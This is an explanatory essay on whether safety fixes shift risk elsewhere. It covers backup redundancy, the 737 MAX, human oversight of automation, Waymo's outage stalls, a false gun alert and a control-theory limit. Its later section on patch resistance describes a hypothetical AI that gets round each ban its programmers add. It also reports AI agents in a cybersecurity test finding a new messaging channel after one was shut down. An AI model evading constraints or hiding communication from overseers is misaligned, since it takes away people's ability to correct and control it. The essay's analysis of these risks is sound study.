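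Sagan's second reason is *shirking*. Unlike an engine, a guard can know that he has a backup, and may become less careful as a result. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, but that alone doesn't show that any of them was careless. They could all have been diligent and still missed the mistake if none of them had the job of checking the switches.

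Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, used Sagan's numbers to show that the size of the effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it falls to zero with six guards. Bunn changed the model so that each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 in one version and 0.95 in another. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

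| Guards | Sagan's model | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds a multiplying model more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run them evidently don't think the guards are useless. He also suggests why each guard might do better in a larger force. Guards may run away if they expect to lose a fight, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. But he had no data on the shape of the curve either, and proposed collecting some through mock attacks on real facilities. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation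 can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at an actual power plant.

The third reason is extra risk-taking, which Tenner also suspected among drivers with antilock brakes. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold had stiffened both rings, and both failed.

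Sagan offers this as an alternative to two other explanations. One is political pressure to launch. The other, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is that officials followed NASA's elaborate rules for deciding which risks were acceptable, and the engineers who objected lacked the data those rules required. The managers' change of mind is fairly strong evidence that the backup mattered, but it does not rule out Vaughan's account, because a manager following such rules would naturally count a second ring in favor of launching. In either case, the managers treated the rings as independent, although one cold night could disable both.

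### Carriers and air traffic control

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts thought that some organizations that depend on backups have good safety records, which would be surprising if backups tended to defeat themselves. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous work, and described *high-reliability organizations*, which operate for long periods with few catastrophic failures. They credited this record to shared priorities, training for emergencies, learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the equipment that catches landing planes, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

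Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations are not the kind Perrow was writing about. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps planes far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its flights. The low-ranking sailor can only stop a landing, which is a simple decision and the safer one. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings are an odd model of safety because they have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

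This reply protects Perrow's theory but could make it impossible to test. If critics classify every organization with a good record as loosely coupled, no record could count against the theory. The fair way to test it would be to rate each system's coupling and complexity before looking at its accidents.

Air traffic control also counts against Perrow's pessimism. Planes fly fast and close to one another around airports, so a badly organized system could be very tightly coupled. Designers loosened the coupling by adding space and time between planes, without having to give up flying. This supports the view of Dulac and colleagues that engineers can change the properties that make a system dangerous. Redundancy can work well in a more loosely coupled system because a fault in one part is less likely to disable the others.

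### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions its nose tended to pitch up. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If a sensor reported too high an angle while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

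Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed maneuvers but later extended it to lower speeds. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing let MCAS move it further. Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that relying on a single sensor contradicted long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

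On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. A sensor had falsely reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS, an automated flight control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for responding when the stabilizer moves on its own, but the order did not change MCAS (FAA, *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). On March 10, 2019, false data from a single sensor again activated MCAS, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13.

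The crashes meet the three-condition test. Boeing knew about the pitch-up tendency, a false sensor reading could not have moved the stabilizer in this way without MCAS, and forcing the nose down is a different failure from the original tendency to pitch up. The new instructions issued between the crashes were an incomplete fix, because the same failure happened again. They relied on pilots to recognize the problem quickly. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, while Boeing's simulator data showed pilots taking more than ten.

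In its final review, from November 2020, the FAA identified three safety issues in MCAS itself. The redesign described in Boeing's *737 Updates* addressed all three.

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on data from one sensor | Compares both sensors before acting |
| Reset itself and could push the nose down repeatedly | Activates only once |
| Could move the stabilizer too far for pilots to counteract | Never exceeds what a pilot can counteract with the control column |

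All three were failures of execution, since Boeing corrected them and kept MCAS. The missing warning to pilots was too, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists an alert for disagreement between the sensors among the required changes. The extension to lower speeds is harder to classify. It was a reasonable use of an existing function, but it made a false activation more dangerous, so Boeing should have reconsidered how much evidence to require before MCAS activated.

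Any function that can push the nose down without a command from the pilot carries an inherent risk of doing so at the wrong time. A plane whose shape made it handle well would not have needed the function or carried the risk, which is why Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove a hazard where possible. But changing an airliner's shape can create other problems, and it would have been expensive for a company hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo.

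The redesign also shows that the value of a second sensor depends on how engineers use it. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. If either sensor alone could activate MCAS, adding the second would roughly double the false activations, to one flight in 50,000. If both must agree, the rate falls to one in 10 billion, provided the sensors fail independently. Ice or a maintenance error that affected both would make false activations much more common. Requiring agreement also means that MCAS will not help when one sensor fails. That seems a good tradeoff, because losing MCAS leaves the plane with a handling weakness in certain conditions, while a false activation could push it toward the ground.

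Perrow could rightly describe MCAS as a protective function that created a new kind of accident. But the crashes do not fit his claim that nobody can foresee such accidents. Only a few steps led from one bad sensor to the nose dropping, and an analyst could have found them by asking what MCAS would do with a false reading.

The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane. In an internal survey that November, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced "undue pressure."

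## Human backup and its limits

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to recognize and overcome a false MCAS activation, just as Uber had relied on the operator in Tempe. Having a person check a machine and take over when it fails is a common fix for unreliable automation. It appeals to designers because they don't have to predict what will go wrong, as long as the person notices the problem and can deal with it.

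In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to backing up automated systems. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to write rules for, which leaves the operator with the hardest ones. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

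Taking over from an automated system takes skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can steady a process with a few well-timed adjustments, but after months of watching a computer do it, the same operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they did for routine control. They also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

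Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

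### Practice, attention and trust

Bainbridge ran no experiment, but later researchers tested parts of her argument. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without its help. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

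The doctors were experienced, so poor training is an unlikely cause of the drop. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The results are a warning that doctors' skills can fade within months, but the study needs to be repeated.

Researchers use the term *out-of-the-loop* for the difficulty people have in noticing a fault and taking control after automation has been doing the work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about 33 percent of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges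 to watch caught nearly all of them. A system that performs steadily therefore seems to encourage inattention when its supervisor is busy with other work, though inattention is not inevitable.

Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Some took more than 20 seconds. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

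*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without the aid did so 97 percent of the time. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed the bad advice about two-thirds of the time.

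Training does not reliably remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

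This comparison probably overstates the harm of having an adviser. The higher-scoring doctors had good advice, which may explain part of the gap. A group with no AI would have shown how much the bad advice lowered scores. The flight task did include a group without the aid, and students who had the aid were worse at catching the events it missed.

### The San Francisco power cut

When an automated system requests help if its confidence is low, people don't have to watch a screen all day. Waymo's remote staff, for example, answer requests from its robotaxis rather than supervising each car continuously. This avoids much of the attention problem, but it works only if someone is free to answer.

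On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a "confirmation check" from a person first. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced a surge of requests, and the staff fell behind. Some cars blocked already congested streets while they waited for answers.

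At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had coped with the early stages of the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the outage continued into the evening, the cars met more dark intersections and sent more requests to remote assistants. Waymo had about 70 of these assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the fleet they served at about 3,000 cars nationwide.

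Waymo's data for the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED both describe these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to have counted stops as cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its vehicles entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., which would mean an average of about two stops per car.

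Counts of the cars that people had to move manually also differ slightly. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 and that first responders moved a car twice. Most of the 1,593 stops therefore ended without anyone going out to the car, but even a short stop can matter in an emergency. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

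City emergency staff also had to wait for Waymo's help with such obstructions. The city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the co-chief executive did not confirm to the mayor until 8:24 p.m. that the locations he had reported were clear.

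Waymo also faced conflicting duties. Its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company had not immediately canceled trips because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Continuing the trips protected passengers who might otherwise have had to get out in a blackout, but it also kept cars driving through intersections where they might need help.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says the cars stalled because cellular service failed and they lost contact with their base. Smith raised this possibility soon after the outage in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and also wondered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's explanation, that its staff were overloaded, seems more likely to be the main cause, because it accounts for why the cars did well early on and worse as requests accumulated. CBS News also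 reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed. But this explanation comes from the company itself, and a weak phone network could have lengthened the delays.

By Waymo's account, the confirmation checks meet the three-condition test for at least some of the stops. The checks addressed a known deficiency, the cars' uncertainty at unusual intersections. A blocked street is a different kind of failure from a wrong decision about when to cross. Without the checks, cars that already had a workable rule for dark signals could have kept moving. Others might have stopped anyway because they faced something the rule did not cover, such as a police officer directing traffic.

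### Why the queue outlasted the surge

Suppose 40 cars a minute request help for ten minutes, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. After ten minutes, the staff have answered 100 of the 400 requests, and 300 cars are still waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the staff need another half hour to answer the rest.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting |
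|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Seventy assistants may be plenty for 3,000 cars that run into separate problems at separate times, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. The company in this example would still look heavily overstaffed from daily totals alone, because its staff could answer 14,400 requests in a day, 36 times as many as they received.

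Doubling the staff would leave 200 cars waiting after ten minutes and clear them in another ten. Cutting the requests by three-quarters would prevent a lasting queue without more staff, because ten requests would arrive each minute and the staff could answer ten. To keep up with 40 requests a minute without either change, five people would have to answer each one in seven and a half seconds instead of 30, and they would probably start approving whatever the car proposed.

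Delays can also create more requests. Suppose each waiting car blocks enough traffic to cause one new request every 30 minutes. With 300 cars waiting, ten new requests arrive each minute, as many as the staff can answer, so the queue never shrinks. The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If the car at the front of a line is 250th in the queue, helping the cars behind it first doesn't get them moving. Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have, though he called this speculation. Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

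Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Wang reports that, according to Jain, the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet in a regionwide outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not give the hearing a figure for additional staff.

The effect of removing the check on safety depends on how often the staff had been correcting the cars. The check added little except delay if staff agreed with the car nearly every time, but catching one dangerous mistake in every thousand requests could matter for a fleet that crosses 7,000 dark signals in a day. In its explanation of the outage, Waymo does not say how often its staff disagreed with a car.

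When another power cut affected traffic signals in San Francisco on July 18, 2026, Waymo paused part of its service as a precaution, according to World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. The pause was probably sensible, but it made the outage at best a partial test of the software change.

Experts disagree about whether to reduce human checks or add people to make them. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the same Cyprus Mail report, Koopman warns that an earthquake would have been a more serious problem.

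Riggs is probably right about dark signals, because the cars already had a rule for them. But in an earthquake, hundreds of cars could encounter cracked roads, fallen wires and people running between vehicles, and no simple instruction would cover them all. The cars would ask for help with the hard cases that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people, and Waymo would still need enough staff to answer them.

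### The Fourth of July, 2026

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the north of the city for a fireworks show. More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the show's only parking area, according to a photo caption in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Elsewhere, several robotaxis lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that human drivers slowly realized they would have to pass the whole line.

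The cause seems to have been different from December's. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed. Some cars ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. No report mentions widespread dark traffic signals or a surge of confirmation requests, so the earlier software change would not have helped much. But Waymo declined to say how many cars had trouble and has not published an account as detailed as its December one, so slow remote assistance could still have played a part.

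It is also unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. Uber blamed Waymo, telling city supervisors that blocked roads had affected the whole area. Barmann (2026) notes in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that the two companies compete. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things," though he wants the state to consider banning Waymo from the streets during major events.

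Human backup works poorly when the emergency that stops the cars also hinders the people who could move them, as happened in December and July. City officials said that tow trucks took hours to reach disabled robotaxis on July 4 because they were caught in the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The mayor's letter to the state also cited reports that manual overrides for public safety workers "did not work as designed," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

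For the Fleet Week celebrations in October 2026, the city barred robotaxis from the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days. Such a ban reduces the need for human backup, but it also takes a transport option from people who might need one, so it works better for a scheduled event than for an earthquake.

### A canceled alert in Baltimore County

Human backup can also fail when the person checking the machine gets the answer right. On the evening of October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert gun-detection software connected to the school's cameras flagged him as possibly holding a weapon. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. His crumpled chip bag had apparently triggered the alert.

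By then, the school district's security department had already reviewed the alert and canceled it. The principal had not realized this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The principal described the review, the cancellation and the call to police in a letter to families.

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. That is a fair defense of the software and the security staff, but it doesn't cover what happened next. The check could protect the student only if it determined whether anyone called the police, and the principal could act on the original alert without the reviewers' agreement. As with the unconnected button in Huntington Park, the people involved had not made the necessary arrangement with each other.

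The reviewers overruled the software, and the principal was acting on outdated information, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. A principal who believes a student may have a gun has good reason to hurry. More careful reviewers would not have helped, but a rule that only the security department could request an armed response might have. That rule would have its own risk, because a real attack could begin while the principal waited for the department to answer.

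### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a school district's cameras capture a million objects in people's hands in a year, and ten of those objects are guns. The software detects 99 percent of guns and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless objects. It will flag about ten guns and about 1,000 phones, umbrellas and chip bags, so only about 1 percent of its alerts will be real.

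In general, if a proportion *p* of the objects are guns, the software recognizes a proportion *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the harmless objects, the share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is much smaller than *f*, false alerts outnumber real ones whatever the value of *s*. By Tenner's figures, about 2 percent of the calls from automatic security systems in Philadelphia were real.

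A human reviewer can greatly improve this share. Suppose each reviewer forwards 99 percent of the guns and 5 percent of the harmless objects.

| Stage | Guns | Harmless objects | Share that are guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on camera | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the software | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After one reviewer | 9.8 | 50 | 16% |
| After a second reviewer | 9.7 | 2.5 | 80% |

The last row assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they both look at the same picture. Omnilert said the image from Kenwood closely resembled a person holding a gun. A live view from another camera would probably help more than a second opinion on the same image.

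The first reviewer also has the kind of job Bainbridge warned about. Over a 180-day school year, 1,000 false alerts average five to six a day, and a real gun appears about once every 18 days. After a hundred false alerts about chip bags and umbrellas, a reviewer may start dismissing alerts at a glance, and the 99 percent in the table would then be too optimistic.

The district could make the software stricter about what it flags. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless object in 10,000 but recognized 90 percent of guns, it would produce nine real alerts and about 100 false ones a year. The share of real alerts would rise from 1 percent to about 8 percent, but the software would miss one gun a year instead of one every ten years. Keeping the current setting means 900 more false alerts. Checking them takes a few hours if somebody only has to look at a picture, so catching more guns is probably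 worth it. The false alerts are far more dangerous if each one sends armed officers to a student.

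## Does every fix move the problem elsewhere?

The safety records of airlines and robotaxis suggest that not every fix moves the problem elsewhere. Some fixes do, such as a stricter setting on the gun-detection software, which would replace some false alerts with missed guns. A theorem in control engineering proves that something close to this is unavoidable in one kind of machine, and some AI researchers expect it of any system that searches hard for a high score, but neither argument covers most fixes.

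### A limit on steadiness

Suppose the park robot's camera sits on a motorized mount. When people cross the footbridge, the bridge sways and the picture shakes, so the mount measures its tilt and runs its motors to cancel the movement. Engineers call this *feedback* because the machine measures a result and uses it to make a correction. Feedback can make the shaking worse because the motors respond slightly late. If the bridge shakes fast enough, the mount may already be swinging left when the motors push it left, which adds to the swing.

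*Sensitivity*, written S, measures how strongly disturbances get through. If S is 0.1, the picture shakes a tenth as much as it would with the motors off, and if S is 2, it shakes twice as much. S varies with the frequency of the shaking, which engineers measure in radians per second (about 6.3 rad/s is one full cycle per second). The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered that if the mount and its controller are both stable on their own,

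∫ ln |S| dω = 0,

where the integral covers every frequency ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces the shaking and positive where feedback increases it, so the two have to cancel. This is true of every controller that keeps the mount stable. A cleverer design can only choose where to put the extra shaking.

Suppose the controller cuts S to 0.1 at all frequencies from 0 to 10 rad/s. The logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so this range contributes −23 to the integral, and other frequencies have to contribute +23. If the motors and sensors behave predictably only up to 40 rad/s, the +23 has to come from frequencies between 10 and 40. Spread evenly, it gives a logarithm of about 0.768, so S is about 2.15. Vibrations between 10 and 40 rad/s therefore shake the picture more than twice as much as they would with the motors off.

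| S from 0 to 10 rad/s | Average S above 10 if hardware works up to 20 rad/s | Up to 40 rad/s | Up to 100 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.64 | 1.67 |

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that this is a real restriction because physical hardware can respond very precisely only up to a certain frequency. Some theorists had argued otherwise, because the dirt could be spread thinly over infinitely many higher frequencies, but even a thin layer requires that precision at every frequency it covers.

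Moving the shaking can still be a great improvement. Suppose that with the motors off, slow swaying at 5 rad/s moves the picture by 10 millimeters and footsteps at 20 rad/s move it by 1 millimeter. The controller from the example changes these movements to 1 millimeter and about 2 millimeters. If swaying instead moved the picture by 1 millimeter and footsteps moved it by 10, the same controller would make the shaking much worse. The theorem fixes the total of the logarithms, but how much the picture shakes also depends on which disturbances occur.

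The robot itself is harder to steady than its camera, because a two-legged machine falls over without control. For an unstable machine the integral is positive, so the increases outweigh the reductions. Stein explains this with a broomstick balanced on a hand. If all the weight is at the top, the integral equals π√(g/L), where L is the stick's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. He assumes a person can respond to movements up to about 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the lowest level at which a person could hold S across the whole range is about 2.3 for a one-meter stick and 5.2 for a 25-centimeter stick, which is why most people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

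Such a calculation could have shortened a dispute about the X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its computers. The design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong before they all concluded that the plane could barely meet the usual military standards for stability. At NASA, Grauer (2025) checked Stein's analysis in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* and confirmed its general insights but not its estimate of the hardware's limit. Stein had set the limit at 40 rad/s, mainly because of vibrations in the airframe, but according to NASA documents the first of these occurs at about 70 rad/s. In Stein's simplified model, S peaks at about 1.7 with a limit of 40 and about 1.4 with a limit of 70, so the size of the unavoidable penalty depended on facts about the airplane that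 were easy to get wrong.

The theorem in this form applies to a single feedback loop whose behavior does not change over time and whose response doubles when the disturbance doubles. The loop's response must also fall off fast enough at high frequencies. Grauer requires a *relative degree* greater than one, which means roughly that doubling a high frequency cuts the response to a quarter or less. Researchers have extended the result to systems with delays and to systems with several inputs and outputs, but real machines only approximate these conditions.

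Safety in general has no known equivalent of this integral. The mount's trade-off arises because the same motors, responding to the same measurements, must handle every frequency. The park could instead stiffen the footbridge, which would reduce the shaking before it reached the mount, or buy faster motors, which would reduce the penalty, as the table shows. Uber's decision to move its radars away from Volvo's frequencies was a similar fix. It removed a source of interference, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an equally large problem elsewhere.

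### The nearest option still allowed

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a problem *patch-resistant* if it tends to reappear in another form after simple fixes. He does not mean that it is unsolvable. His main explanation is the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which a system barred from its best option switches to the most similar one still allowed.

The park robot would behave this way under its original score if it could plan its own shows. Dancing on the footbridge earns many points because it stops everyone who wants to cross. If the managers forbid dancing on the bridge, the highest-scoring place left is probably the foot of its steps, where the audience blocks the same people. A ban on dancing within ten meters of the bridge would move the show just outside that limit.

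Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose programmers tell it to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more intelligent, it finds new options, and the programmers forbid each one they dislike.

| What the AI plans | What the programmers then forbid |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving people heroin |
| Giving people cocaine | Every prohibited drug they can list |
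| Inventing a drug that is not on the list | Forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Building a separate machine to give people heroin | Using machines to do it |
| Paying people to give others heroin | Any involuntary drugging, by people or machines |
| Advertising heroin so that people take it willingly | Persuading people to use drugs |

After the last ban, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything seems fine. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

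Small penalties fail here because another option usually scores almost as high as the forbidden one. Suppose heroin scores 90 for happiness, jokes score 40, and 49 other harmful options have the scores from 41 to 89, one each. Forbidding heroin lowers the AI's best available score by only one point, since it can switch to the option that scores 89. The programmers would have to think of all 50 harmful options and ban each one before telling jokes became the best choice.

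The argument depends on three premises. The AI must choose actions by searching for those that best achieve its goal, so that whatever made a forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. The options must be too numerous and varied for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer can forbid the center square and be sure no other square is almost the center. And the AI must lack a full definition of what people want. A chess program can search an enormous number of positions without needing endless patches, because its designers can state exactly what counts as a win.

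The last premise explains why a broader ban may not help either. People easily understand a short rule such as "make people happy, but not in a bad way" because they already know what "bad" covers. Yudkowsky compares this to the word "poisonous," which is simple to say but refers to an extremely complicated set of molecules. If human values are similarly complicated, each patch describes only a small part of them, and a system that searches hard will find an option the description missed.

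There is some evidence from real programs that fixes can move a problem elsewhere. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. It used warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that stay behind the battle, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organizers slowed such swaps, but by Lenat's account their rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet. In June 2026, OpenAI shut down a channel through which some of its AI agents were exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test, although it had not worked out what they were doing. By July, agents in the test had found a better channel.

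Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied that a system might learn the general lesson from several patches. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner forbids those too. The robot could infer from these examples what behavior the bans are meant to prevent, rather than treat each ban as a separate rule. Even the first ban requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize white vases in different rooms and lighting.

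The vases are a favorable case because the intended rule, "don't break vases," is simpler than a growing list of colors. Sometimes the wrong rule is simpler. For example, if people reward a robot by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may fit its experience better than "do what people want." Armstrong asked whether a system could infer from a wide range of patches that it should not imprison small children, without also learning to manipulate the people who write the patches. It is unclear how many examples that would take.

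Another objection is that the argument assumes strong optimization. If the park robot can only choose among five approved dances, banning one leaves four harmless ones and no similar dance that gets around the ban. A system that stops at the first acceptable plan may never reach the strange ones. Critics add that sensible designers would not build a machine that maximizes a crude goal minus a list of penalties, since that approach obviously fails. Yudkowsky expects many other designs to turn out to contain a strong search as well.

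This seems to me the right place to draw the line.

Patch resistance is a serious worry for a system that searches widely and keeps gaining abilities, because bans that worked last year may not cover the options it finds this year. It is a much weaker reason to distrust repairs to an ordinary machine, such as an engine, which has no search process that could find a way around a new inspection for cracks.

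### How often repairs go wrong

Counting faulty repairs is a more direct test. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs that had appeared after release in four large operating systems (Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years). They looked for incorrect fixes that had affected users, then examined what mistakes the developers had made and why. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes were incorrect. However, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, treats "incorrect" as covering incomplete fixes as well as fixes with unexpected side effects. Only those with side effects could meet the three-condition test.

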